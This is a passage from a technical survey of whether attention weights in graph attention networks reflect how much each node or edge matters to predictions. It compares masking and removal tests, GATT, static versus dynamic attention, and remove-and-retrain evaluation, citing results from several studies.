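Zero weights can also be tested by restoring them. *When Should Graph Attention Be Sparse?* (2026) replaces the softmax with a function that can produce exact zeros. On Roman-Empire, a graph of words from an encyclopedia article, 42% of the weights were zero. Switching the trained model to softmax gave every dropped edge some weight again, and accuracy fell from 72.4% to 65.4%. The pattern of zeros clearly affected accuracy, but the switch also reduced the weight on the other edges, so the restored edges may not account for the whole loss.

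The edges that every head dropped were also uninformative in the data, since only 9.3% of them in the first layer and 1.0% in the second joined words of the same class, compared with 43.3% of all edges. These edges made up at most 0.3% of the graph, however, because an edge that one head dropped usually kept some weight in another.

### A test on hospital data

A test outside graphs adds confidence intervals but lacks a random control. In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) use attention over 37 variables in hospital records, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, to predict the next reading of each. They masked the three variables with the most attention, or the three with the least, by setting their weights to zero and rescaling the rest, as Serrano and Smith had done. They compared the squared error with and without masking on the same predictions, which removes the variation that comes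 from some readings being harder to predict than others.

Masking the top three raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, with a 95% interval from 0.0415 to 0.0420. Masking the bottom three lowered it by 0.000011, with an interval from 0.0000105 to 0.0000119. The intervals are narrow because the test covers many predictions, but they don't include the variation between training runs, which was large for the removal effects in the French forecasts.

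The comparison is also an easy test for attention. The bottom three of 37 variables may have almost no weight, so masking them hardly changes the calculation, while the top three can have a great deal. In one prediction of blood lactate that Joshi and Hauskrecht describe, the top three had half of the total weight, and removing them would double every other weight. Masking raised the error roughly nineteenfold from its normal level of about 0.0023, to four times the error of the worst of the 13 competing models in the paper. The size of this increase suggests that masking disturbed the network as well as depriving it of information. Three random variables would have been a more informative comparison than the bottom three, and three random variables with a similar total weight would have been better still.

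### Why one model can give both results

The designs differ in what they rank, how they measure importance and what they compare:

| Study | Units | Measure of importance | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GraphToolbox* | 24 edges | Inputs replaced by their average | Whole ranking |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2 meta-paths | Gradients | Each meta-path across 100 runs |
| Behrad and colleagues | 7 regions per photograph | Vectors set to zero | Highest-first, random and lowest-first |
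| Feng and colleagues | Neighbours of each node | Neighbours removed, weights rescaled | Top against random |
| Joshi and Hauskrecht | 37 variables | Weights set to zero, rest rescaled | Top three against bottom three |

Top-*k* tests mostly favour attention, as they did in the street scenes of Panagiotaki and colleagues, but tests of whole rankings give mixed results. The same model can produce both outcomes because a top-*k* test depends on the size of the removal effects, while a rank correlation counts every pair of inputs equally.

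If masking a random region in the photograph model lowers the probability by 0.037 on average, the seven single-region effects add up to about 0.26. The top region's 0.180 is roughly 70% of that total, and the other six average only 0.013. If attention always ranked that region first and ordered the other six at random, masking the top region would still have about five times the effect of masking a random one. But Kendall's correlation would average only 0.29 and Spearman's 0.38, because only 6 of the 21 pairs of regions include the top region.

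The deletion curves would not reveal the disorder either, because they would still fall in the expected order. Highest-first masking removes the vital region immediately, random masking removes it halfway through on average, and lowest-first masking removes it last. Behrad and colleagues do not report a rank correlation, so we don't know how well attention orders the other six regions.

The correlation can also be high when attention ranks the wrong edge first. If attention ranks 24 edges correctly except for swapping the first and fifth, Spearman's correlation is still 0.99. Masking the top-ranked edge would then have only the fifth-largest effect, which could be small. The French correlation of 0.69 therefore doesn't show how often a region's most influential neighbour received the most attention.

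The amount of data also matters. Averaging over thousands of photographs can reveal even a slight tendency for attention to fall on the important region, while a correlation over 24 edges is imprecise even when the true relation is fairly strong.

The relevant result depends on how people use the weights. The top-*k* tests are encouraging for someone who looks only at the most highlighted region of a photograph. Someone who compares the thickness of every line in a drawing of a graph needs the whole ranking to be right, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

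## Whether the raw attention weight is the right thing to rank

A masking test can give a low correlation because the experimenter ranked inputs by the wrong number, even if the attention weights contain the right information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a learned combination of a language model's attention weights predicted the effects of masking well, although the average of the same weights predicted them poorly. On graphs, the problem can arise even in a single layer with one head.

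### Weight and message size

A graph attention layer adds up weighted messages, so neighbour $j$ contributes the vector $\alpha_{ij} W h_j$ to node $i$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed ranking the inputs of an attention layer by the length of this vector:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} W h_j \rVert = \alpha_{ij}\, \lVert W h_j \rVert$$

A large weight then has little effect if the message is close to zero. For node Q in the earlier example, the products equal the removal effects under message suppression, so this ranking correctly places Z above Y.

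Kobayashi and colleagues tested the idea on BERT, an early Transformer language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 text samples from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that BERT gives very large weights to commas, full stops and the marker that separates two passages. But changing the weights on that marker hardly affected the model's predictions, apparently because the messages from these tokens are small. For the marker, weight and message size had a Spearman correlation of −0.69, so a large weight usually went with a small message. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

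Even among ordinary words, ranking by attention weight overstates how much the common ones contribute. Rarer words had larger messages, with a Spearman correlation of 0.75 between message size and frequency rank, but attention weight was almost uncorrelated with frequency rank (0.06).

Graphs have no separator token, so weights and message sizes may not offset each other as strongly there. But the graph attention formula doesn't keep the messages equally large, and correcting for their size takes almost no extra computation because the layer has already computed $Wh_j$. This correction still ignores the direction of the messages, and accounting for direction improved the ranking further in Cunningham and Muça Cirone's tests.

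### One ranking for every receiver

The standard layer also limits how well its weights can reflect what matters to a particular node. Brody and colleagues proved that each head ranks neighbours in the same order for every receiver, and the proof is short. Split the learned vector $a$ into a half $a_1$ that multiplies the receiver's vector and a half $a_2$ that multiplies the neighbour's. The attention score becomes

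$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(r_i + s_j), \qquad r_i = a_1^\top W h_i, \quad s_j = a_2^\top W h_j$$

The receiver's term $r_i$ is the same for all of its neighbours. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so the neighbour with the largest $s_j$ always gets the largest weight. If all the sums $r_i + s_j$ are positive, LeakyReLU leaves them alone and the receiver's term cancels completely:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(r_i)\exp(s_j)}{\sum_k \exp(r_i)\exp(s_k)} = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)}$$

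If all the sums are negative, LeakyReLU multiplies them by 0.2. The receiver's term cancels again, but the weights are more even. Suppose two neighbours, M and N, have $s$ values of 2 and 0. A receiver with $r = 1$ gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12, one with $r = -1$ gives them 0.77 and 0.23, and one with $r = -3$ gives them 0.60 and 0.40. The receiver changes how much the weights differ but never their order. Because of this cancellation, ten regions with the same neighbourhood in the dense graph of French regions had practically identical weights.

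Brody and colleagues call this static attention. It limits what a masking test can show. If M matters more to one paper and N matters more to another, a single head must rank M and N wrongly for one of those papers.

Using several heads loosens the restriction, because each head has its own order. Suppose one head gives M more weight than N, and another gives N more weight than M. One receiver might give M weights of 0.88 and 0.40 in the two heads, and another might give it 0.60 and 0.12, with the rest going to N in each case. M's average weight is then 0.64 for the first receiver and 0.36 for the second, so averaging puts M first for one receiver and N first for the other, even though the order within each head is the same for both.

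To show the limits of static attention, Brody and colleagues designed a lookup task. Half of the nodes hold a letter and a number, and the other half hold only a letter. Each letter-only node has edges from all the nodes that hold both, and the network must predict its missing number by finding the neighbour with the same letter. A standard layer with one head could not fit even the training data. With eight heads, it fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs.

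Their revised layer, GATv2, moves $a$ outside the nonlinear function:

$$e_{ij} = a^\top \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(W[h_i \,\|\, h_j])$$

LeakyReLU now acts on each component of a vector that mixes receiver and neighbour, so the receiver's contribution to the score can no longer be separated from the neighbour's. For example, suppose each node is described by a single number, and choose $W$ so that the two components are $h_i - h_j$ and $h_j - h_i$. If both entries of $a$ are −1, the score is $-0.8\,|h_i - h_j|$, which is highest for the neighbours most like the receiver. If the neighbours have values 1 and 5, the neighbour with value 1 scores higher for a receiver with value 2, but the neighbour with value 5 scores higher for a receiver with value 4. GATv2 solved the lookup task perfectly with one head, even with 100 keys.

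A trained model does not always use this freedom. In the French demand model, GATv2's weights still depended almost entirely on the sending region. A fixed order may also suit some data. According to Brody and colleagues, Veličković agreed that older datasets such as Cora might contain nodes that are important to all the others, in which case static attention would be enough.

### What later layers do to a weight

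In a network with several layers, an edge's weight in one layer does not show how much of its message reaches the prediction. Shin and colleagues work this out by drawing the calculation as a tree. The root is the target, the node that the network is classifying. The next level contains the target again and its neighbours, and each node on that level has itself and its own neighbours below it.

The earlier example of an edge that scores 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475 comes from an artificial graph of infections, where the edge runs from node 40 to the target, node 27. The edge occurs twice in the tree, once in the second layer and once in the first, where the target's self-loop reduces its contribution.

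A more distant edge, from node 70 to node 40, occurs only once. If its first-layer weight were also 0.9, its score would be 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. Plain averaging would instead combine the 0.9 with the edge's second-layer weight, which doesn't affect node 27 because it only changes node 40's final description. Averaging also gives an edge the same score for every target node.

Shin and colleagues call their method GATT and show that matrix multiplication gives the same scores without drawing any trees. Let $A(m)$ be the table of attention weights in layer $m$, with receivers as rows and senders as columns. In a network of $L$ layers, the score of the edge from $j$ to $i$ for target $v$ is

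$$\phi^v_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A(L)\,A(L-1)\cdots A(m+1)\big]_{vi}\,\big[A(m)\big]_{ij}$$

For each layer $m$, the first factor adds up the products of later weights along every route from $i$ to $v$, and the second is the edge's own weight. When $m = L$ there are no later layers, so the first factor is 1 if $i$ is the target and 0 otherwise. GATT corrects for position in the network but leaves out message size and the nonlinear functions between layers.

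### GATT's correlation with removal effects

Shin and colleagues compared GATT with plain averaging on four citation graphs and three small graphs of university web pages (Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin). For 100 random targets in each dataset, they reduced the attention on one edge at a time and recorded the fall in the predicted class's probability. They did this for every edge that could affect the target. The Pearson correlations for two-layer networks with one head were:

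| Dataset | GAT, GATT | GAT, averaging | GATv2, GATT | GATv2, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

In the standard network, the same attention weights look almost useless or highly informative depending on how the experimenter combines them. The 0.18 found by averaging the layers on Cora therefore doesn't show that attention itself is uninformative.

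Averaging does even worse on rank correlation. On Cora, its Spearman correlation was −0.12, so edges with more average attention tended to matter slightly less, while GATT's was 0.65. On Arxiv, GATT's Spearman correlation was only 0.26, despite a Pearson correlation of 0.78. A few edges with large effects probably account for most of the Pearson correlation, and GATT ranks the remaining edges much less well. GATT's advantage over averaging also shrank in some larger models. On Pubmed, GATT's correlation in three-layer networks fell from 0.85 with one head to 0.60 with eight.

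The GATv2 results are harder to explain. On Cora, GATv2 was as accurate as the standard network (83% against 82%), yet GATT's correlation was only 0.10. Two versions of SuperGAT, another graph attention design, gave 0.13 and 0.17. Shin and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that static attention helps because weights with a fixed order behave more predictably. But a fixed order doesn't by itself make the heavier edges matter more. The masking may be part of the reason. It sets an edge's score to zero, which can lower or raise the edge's weight, and GATv2's scores may lie in a different range than the standard network's.

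GATT did much better with GATv2 at identifying which edges would change the predicted class if removed. On Cora, an edge that changed the class scored higher than one that didn't in 96% of comparisons with GATT, compared with 62% with averaging. So GATv2's attention weights can be informative about removal effects despite the low correlations. They may identify the few edges that change the class without matching the size of the smaller effects.

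### How much of the gain comes from counting

GATT differs from averaging partly because it adds up an edge's occurrences in the tree, which favours edges close to the target. Shin and colleagues tested two reduced versions on standard networks. One adds up the raw weights of all the occurrences and ignores the dilution by later layers. The other includes the dilution but averages over the occurrences, so an edge gains nothing from occurring more often. The Pearson correlations were:

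| Dataset and layers | GATT | No dilution | No counting | Plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 2 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Cora, 3 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Citeseer, 2 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Citeseer, 3 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Pubmed, 2 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Pubmed, 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

In the two-layer networks, adding up raw weights achieves 84% to 92% of GATT's improvement over plain averaging. In the three-layer networks it achieves 46% to 71%, because there are more later weights to dilute an early one. Counting clearly has a large effect, but the table can't isolate its contribution because both reduced versions, unlike plain averaging, use only weights on a route to the target, and all four scores include attention weights.

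An edge's place in the graph could produce much of the correlation even without learned attention. Suppose every node in a two-layer network has three neighbours and a self-loop, and all the attention weights are 0.25. An edge into the target scores 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.3125, and an edge one step further away scores 0.0625. GATT would rank the near edge five times as high although their attention weights are equal. Near edges also tend to have larger removal effects, because their messages go through fewer steps before the prediction. The number of neighbours matters too, because equal weights are larger in small neighbourhoods, where removing one neighbour usually has a larger effect.

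Some results suggest that attention adds something beyond position. GATv2 has the same tree as the standard network, so each edge occurs equally often in both, yet GATv2's correlations were low. Counting how often an edge occurs evidently doesn't guarantee a high correlation by itself, although the masking problem may have hidden a high correlation in GATv2. Shin and colleagues also adapted GATT to networks that classify whole graphs, where every node serves as a target, so distance from a single target can't explain the result. On a dataset of molecules, GATT scored 0.87 at picking out the edges that changed the prediction, while averaging scored 0.47 (0.5 is chance). On a dataset of hospital contacts, their scores were almost the same (0.60 and 0.57).

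An experimenter could settle the question by recomputing GATT with every attention weight set to 1 divided by the number of neighbours, counting the node itself, and correlating the new scores with the same removal effects. If the correlation on Cora were still close to 0.85, the learned weights would be adding little to what the graph's shape already shows. Shuffling the learned weights within each neighbourhood would test the same thing while keeping their unevenness. Shin and colleagues compared GATT with random scores, which are a much weaker control because they ignore the graph's shape as well as the weights.

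### Whether small changes to the graph reorder the weights

A ranking is also less useful if a small, irrelevant change to the graph reorders it. In the first layer, adding an edge can't reorder a node's existing neighbours. The ratio of two weights is

$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{ik}} = \exp(e_{ij} - e_{ik})$$

which depends only on the two neighbours' own scores, so a new neighbour shrinks both weights by the same factor. Structural deletion does the reverse, enlarging the surviving weights by a common factor. From the second layer on, an added edge can also change the node descriptions that go into the scores, and then the order can change.

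Edges are easiest to reorder when their weights are nearly equal, because a tiny change in a score can then move an edge up or down the ranking. Fountoulakis and colleagues proved that, for a family of random graphs with two classes, most of the standard layer's weights are almost uniform with high probability when the classes' features lie close together.

Gany, Landrier and colleagues (2026), in *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs*, calculated a worst-case limit on how much a standard graph attention network's outputs can change when edges change. They separate the effect of changed neighbourhoods from that of changed descriptions. Their limit is never lower than the trivial limit on the distance between the network's outputs for any two graphs. This is because they count all of a node's attention as moved whenever its neighbourhood changes, even if a new neighbour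 receives only 1% of it. The result therefore doesn't show how stable graph attention is in practice, and Gany and colleagues recommend basing future limits on the attention that added and removed neighbours actually receive.

Deliberate attacks can stop attention weights from matching the effects of removing inputs. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, added 20 nodes to each of several graphs and chose the new nodes' features to do as much damage as possible. On Amazon-Photo, a graph of 7,650 products, a standard graph attention network's F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.24. They report adding 20 edges, but in a two-layer network, 20 edges attached at random would reach only about 640 products, too few to explain such a large drop, so they may have added 20 edges for each new node.

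Hu and colleagues also deleted up to half of the edges in order of attention and fitted a line to the share of originally correct predictions that stayed correct. Before the attack, this share fell by about 13 percentage points for every 10% of edges deleted when they deleted the most attended edges first, and by about 4 points when they started with the least attended. After the attack, deleting the least attended edges made more predictions correct. They conclude that attention had completely lost its value as an explanation. Message size may be part of the reason, since the attack could give a new node a message large enough to do harm even at a low weight.

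Their remedy, called FGAI, trains replacement attention weights to meet four demands. The first two concern the overlap between the sets of the $k$ largest entries, $T_k$, in two lists of weights:

$$V_k(x, x') = \frac{1}{k}\,\lvert T_k(x) \cap T_k(x') \rvert$$

The new weights must overlap heavily with the original ones, and they must keep most of their own top $k$ when the weights change by up to a set amount. The predictions must stay close to the original network's and barely move under such changes. On Amazon-Photo, the resulting network had an F1 score of 0.87 before the attack and 0.86 after it. Deleting the most attended edges still did far more damage than deleting the least attended ones.

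The ranking requirement is looser than it sounds because Hu and colleagues set $k$ to about half of all edges. Two random rankings would therefore have an overlap of about 0.5, and the order within the top half can change freely. The definition also applies changes directly to the weights, while users worry about instability caused by changes to the graph.

More fundamentally, none of the four demands compares the weights with removal effects. If the original ranking puts an unimportant neighbour near the top, the first demand encourages FGAI to keep it there. And if an added edge changes which neighbours the network relies on, a faithful ranking has to change too.

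## What it means to remove a node or an edge

A masking test assumes that masking removes only the chosen input. This is hard to achieve in a graph attention network, because an edge both carries a message and takes a share of the attention that would otherwise go to the node's other neighbours. An experimenter can remove the message but keep the edge's share of attention, or remove both, and the choice can reverse the correlation between attention and importance.

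### Four kinds of masking

Message suppression blocks the message along an edge but leaves the other attention weights unchanged. After structural deletion, the remaining weights increase so that they sum to 1 again, as they did when Serrano and Smith rescaled them. An experimenter can also keep the edge and replace the neighbour's features with average ones, as in the test on French regions. The neighbour then still sends a message, but the message contains nothing specific to that neighbour. Shin and colleagues instead set the edge's attention score to zero before the softmax.

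Replacing a feature with its average works better for some features than others. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) replaces continuous features with their average and discrete ones with their most common value. In Cora, each paper's features record which of 1,433 words appear in it. Replacing them with their averages would produce a paper that contains a small fraction of every word, and using the most common values would produce one with almost no words.

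A whole node can be masked by deleting it or by replacing its features with averages. Deleting it removes all its edges, so the attention weights change at every node it sent messages to. If the network classifies whole graphs by adding up the node descriptions, the deleted node also disappears from that sum. Replacing its features leaves its edges in place, and in a network with several layers the node still passes on information from its neighbours.

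The earlier example of node Q, whose output is 2.0, shows how much the kind of masking matters. For the last column, suppose the average message is 2.5 and the weights stay fixed.

| Neighbour | Attention weight | Message | Change under message suppression | Change under structural deletion | Change with the average message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 2 | −1.2 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Y | 0.3 | 1 | −0.3 | +0.43 | +0.45 |
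| Z | 0.1 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.33 | −0.25 |

X has most of the attention, but deleting it doesn't change the output, because Y and Z then have weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and the output is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.0, as before. Ranked by how much the output changes when each is removed, the nodes are in the order X, Z, Y under message suppression and Y, Z, X under structural deletion. The Spearman correlation between attention and the size of the change is therefore 0.5 for suppression and −0.5 for deletion, and the Pearson correlation is 0.81 for suppression and −0.81 for deletion, even though the network and its attention weights are the same. Replacing each node's message with the average message gives the order Y, X, Z and a Spearman correlation of 0.5.

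### A rule for structural deletion

A short calculation explains the result for X. Let $a_j$ be the weight of neighbour $j$, $x_j$ its message and $y$ the node's output, the weighted sum of all the messages. Deleting $j$ takes $a_j x_j$ out of the sum and divides every other weight by $1-a_j$, so the new output is

$$y' = \frac{y - a_j x_j}{1 - a_j}$$

Subtracting $y$ gives the change:

$$y' - y = \frac{a_j}{1 - a_j}\,(y - x_j)$$

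The fraction grows quickly with the weight, from 0.11 at a weight of 0.1 to 1.5 at 0.6 and 9 at 0.9. But the change is this fraction times the distance between the neighbour's message and the node's output. X's message and the output are both 2, so the change is zero whatever X's weight is.

The same change can also be written as $a_j(y' - x_j)$, where $y'$ is the weighted average of the remaining messages. In this form, structural deletion looks like the other kinds of masking. Each one replaces the message $x_j$ with a substitute $r$ and changes the output by

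$$a_j\,(r - x_j)$$

The substitute for a removed message is zero in message suppression, the average message in feature replacement, and the average of the remaining neighbours' messages in structural deletion. Attention predicts the size of removal effects well when the messages are about equally far from the substitute, and poorly when those distances vary a lot.

In a citation graph, a paper's neighbours tend to be on the same topic and may send similar messages. Structurally deleting any one neighbour could then have almost no effect, because the others supply nearly the same message.

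The rule is exact for one head in the first layer, before any nonlinear function, and it works for vectors as well as single numbers. In later layers, the deletion also changes the node descriptions that the network uses to compute its scores. The rule fails if a node has only one neighbour and no self-loop, because the deletion leaves nothing to average.

### Why zeroing a score does not remove an edge

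As paper P's neighbours showed, zeroing a score can lower a weight, leave it alone or raise it. The result can differ even between nodes with identical attention weights. Suppose Q's scores for X, Y and Z are ln 6, ln 3 and 0. Their exponentials are 6, 3 and 1, which gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Scores of ln 2, 0 and −ln 3 have exponentials of 2, 1 and 1/3 and give exactly the same weights. Each score is lower by ln 3, a shift that cancels in the softmax but changes what happens when an experimenter sets one of the scores to zero:

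| Score set to zero | New weight with the higher scores | Change in output | New weight with the lower scores | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.20 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Y | 0.13 | +0.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Z | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.50 |

With the higher scores, masking Z leaves its weight at 0.10 and has no effect. With the lower scores, masking Z raises its weight to 0.25 and the output by 0.5, whereas deleting Z would lower the output by 0.33.

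Such shifts arise easily in the standard graph attention layer, where the receiver's term can cancel in the same way. Suppose neighbours M and N again have terms of 2 and 0. A receiver with a term of 1 and a receiver with a term of 5 both give M a weight of 0.88 and N a weight of 0.12. Setting M's score to zero masks M only partly for the first receiver, where its weight falls to 0.27, but almost completely for the second, where it falls to 0.007.

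Giving an edge a score of minus infinity would make its weight exactly zero, and the weights would still sum to 1, as Shin and colleagues wanted. This has the same effect as deleting the edge within that layer. They avoided deletion because it might give the model unfamiliar inputs, but a node with one fewer neighbour is not unusual on most graphs.

Zeroing the scores may have contributed to both the high correlations for the standard network and the low ones for GATv2. In the example with the higher scores, X loses two thirds of its weight, Y loses 58% and Z loses nothing. If masking removes the largest share of weight from the edges with the most attention, attention will correlate more strongly with the measured effects than if every edge lost its whole weight. With scores in a lower range, the correlation would be weaker, because masking would strengthen some edges. Repeating the test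 with masked scores set to minus infinity instead of zero would show how much both results depend on this choice.

### When deletion and suppression agree

Di Mauro and colleagues showed that structural deletion and message suppression give the same result, for any graph and any set of edges, if the prediction depends only on the final node descriptions and every layer meets two conditions. First, adding a message of zero must not change the result when the layer combines its messages. A sum satisfies this, but a mean does not, since the mean of 2 and 4 is 3 and the mean of 2, 4 and 0 is 2. Second, the number that scales each message must not depend on which other edges exist.

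The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which simply adds up its messages, satisfies both conditions. A graph convolutional network doesn't, because it scales messages by the number of edges at each node. Attention networks don't either, because the softmax divides by a sum over all neighbours. So anyone who runs a masking test on a softmax attention network has to choose between deletion and suppression.

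In the first layer, suppression and deletion produce different outputs only because they give the remaining messages different weights. Removing X by suppression leaves Y and Z with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, while deletion raises these weights to 0.75 and 0.25. The extra weight adds 0.45 × 1 + 0.15 × 5 = 1.2 to the output, raising it from 0.8 to 2.0.

Di Mauro and colleagues also tested untrained networks on a small graph, removing every possible set of edges. The largest difference in a class score was 0.715 for GATv2, 0.605 for a graph convolutional network and zero for GIN. Tests with random weights can show that the two removals may differ, but not by how much in a trained model.

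### Each ranking tested under both removals

For trained models, Di Mauro and colleagues asked whether the kind of removal affects which of two rankings looks better. They used nine datasets for classifying whole graphs, such as molecules or artificial graphs with planted patterns. For each combination of dataset and network, they trained 40 models with two to five layers.

They ranked edges with Integrated Gradients rather than attention. The method gradually increases each edge from zero to full strength and records how the output responds. For a structural ranking, they increased the edge's strength before the network computed attention weights or edge counts, and for a message ranking, they increased only the strength of the message. They then removed up to half of the edges in the order of each ranking, once by structural deletion and once by message suppression, and measured the area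 under the curve of the drop in the predicted class's score.

This gives four areas. Let $F_{SM}$ be the area for the structural ranking tested with message suppression, and name the others in the same way. The quantity of interest is

$$D = (F_{SS} - F_{MS}) + (F_{MM} - F_{SM})$$

The first bracket is the structural ranking's lead under structural deletion, and the second is the message ranking's lead under message suppression. If the kind of removal didn't affect the comparison, the two brackets would cancel and $D$ would be zero.

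GIN served as a control because the two removals should be identical for this model. They agreed to within 0.00001 on all nine datasets, which is consistent with rounding error. Di Mauro and colleagues left one molecular dataset, Tox21, out of the main comparison because its classifiers were little better than guessing. That left 11 cases, eight with graph convolutional networks and three with GATv2.

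$D$ was clearly positive in 10 of the 11 cases, and in nine of those 10, each ranking did better under the removal used to build it. In the tenth, an artificial task about the distance between two patterns, the message ranking did better under both removals. In the remaining case, which used artificial graphs that contain a house or a ring, the interval for $D$ included zero. The differences could be large. When the test used structural deletion on BACE, a dataset of possible drug molecules, GATv2's structural ranking lowered the class score by about 0.67 more than the message ranking, averaged over the deletion curve. When the test used message suppression, the message ranking lowered it by 0.40 more than the structural ranking.

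Some of these results depend on other choices too. When Di Mauro and colleagues treated the two directions of an edge as one unit, each ranking did better under its own removal in all 11 cases. When they used GNNExplainer instead of Integrated Gradients, this was true in only four cases, although repeated runs of GNNExplainer on the same graph often produced quite different rankings.

The evidence on attention networks is limited because all three GATv2 cases involve molecules, so they can't separate the effects of architecture and data, and because the study didn't test rankings by attention weight. An attention weight scales a message while the other weights stay the same, so it might match message suppression better than structural deletion, as it does for Q. That would make suppression the easier test. Di Mauro and colleagues don't consider either removal correct in general. Suppression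 suits questions about the message, and deletion suits questions about the relationship the edge represents.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Masking can also fail to isolate an input's effect because the masked graph is unlike any graph in the network's training data. For example, removing a bond from a molecule may make it chemically impossible. The network's prediction for such an out-of-distribution input can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the missing bond. Message suppression causes a similar problem because the remaining attention weights no longer sum to 1.

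The risk is greater when an experimenter removes or keeps many edges at once. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The group of atoms responsible has only two edges, so a test that keeps just this group gives the network a tiny fragment instead of a molecule. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, found that a trained network represented such fragments of toxic molecules as closer to non-toxic molecules than to toxic ones, and classified them as non-toxic.

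The effect can be large in image classification. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on the masked photographs reached 63.53%, so those photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

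Unfamiliar inputs can also hide the difference between good and bad rankings. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) masked patches of breast scans in order of importance and measured the area under the model's confidence curve, where lower is better. When they filled the patches with a value darker than anything in the real scans, a random order scored 0.355 and Grad-CAM, one of the best methods they tested, scored 0.347. The dark patches were so disruptive that their order hardly mattered. When they instead blocked the patches inside the attention calculation, a random order scored 0.512, Grad-CAM scored 0.336, and the order given by the last layer's attention scored 0.407, clearly better than random. The model was only 57% accurate, and the test covered 116 scans.

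### Retraining on masked inputs

One remedy is to train a new network on masked inputs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Hooker and colleagues call this ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked share with the average colour, and train a network from scratch on the result. A good ranking should make the new network much less accurate than random masking does. The procedure takes a lot of computation; they created 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each.

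An experiment on artificial data compared the original model with models retrained after features were removed. Only four of the 16 features contained information about the label, and the 12 uninformative features were removed first. A good test should give this order the worst possible score. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, which made the order look good, but the retrained models lost no accuracy until informative features were removed.

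Amara and colleagues adapted the method to graphs. At each level of removal, they fine-tuned the existing network on the masked graphs instead of training a new one. As a control, they removed the uninformative edges first. On artificial graphs with a planted house or grid, this reduced the original network's accuracy but not the fine-tuned network's. On MUTAG, removing 90% of the edges, starting with the responsible group, reduced accuracy by about 25 percentage points without fine-tuning and 18 with it. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to explain a much smaller share of the drop on MUTAG than it did for the photographs.

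Even after retraining, the drop in accuracy depends on how edges are removed. Accuracy fell by around ten percentage points when Amara and colleagues deleted edges outright, but by around one point or less when they kept the edges and set their weights to zero. They suggest that a network can still learn from edges left in the graph with zero weight.

### The model or the data

Retraining is a serious problem for testing attention because the network under test is no longer the one that produced the attention weights. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR mainly indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Chen and colleagues draw the same distinction between being true to the model and being true to the data.

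Hooker and colleagues' own artificial data illustrate the objection. All 16 features contained the same random noise, in different proportions, and the four informative ones also contained a weak signal. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it. Those features carry no information about the label by themselves, but the original model relied on them, so at least part of its loss of accuracy was a genuine effect of removing them. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features, so it didn't need the others. Retraining therefore correctly showed that the other 12 aren't needed to predict the label, but wrongly suggested that the original model didn't rely on them.

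The opposite error is to judge inputs unimportant when the original network depended on them. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) points out that a network may leave relevant or redundant features unused. A retrained network can learn to use these, so accuracy stays high even though the inputs essential to the original network are gone. For models that use only some of their inputs, Hooker and colleagues recommend masking the unused ones before retraining. An attention network that gives some edges a weight of exactly zero would need the same precaution.

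A ranking can do well in ROAR without containing any information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with an example in which the inputs are two coin flips and the label is the result of the first. An explanation method selects one of the flips, depending on the model it is explaining. A rule that always selects the first flip ignores the model but still gets the best possible score, because once that flip is removed, no retrained network can predict the label from the second.

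Song and colleagues found a similar effect in real images. Blurring an importance map can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 150 of 162 comparisons. This seems to be because pixels chosen from a blurred map are removed in clumps. Networks retrained on bird photographs reached 28% accuracy when half of each picture was removed as one random rectangle, and 71% when half of the pixels were removed at random. On graphs, removing ten edges around one node could likewise do more harm than removing ten scattered ones, whatever their attention weights. Campagne and colleagues guarded against this in their power-grid test by removing the same share of edges from every feeder.

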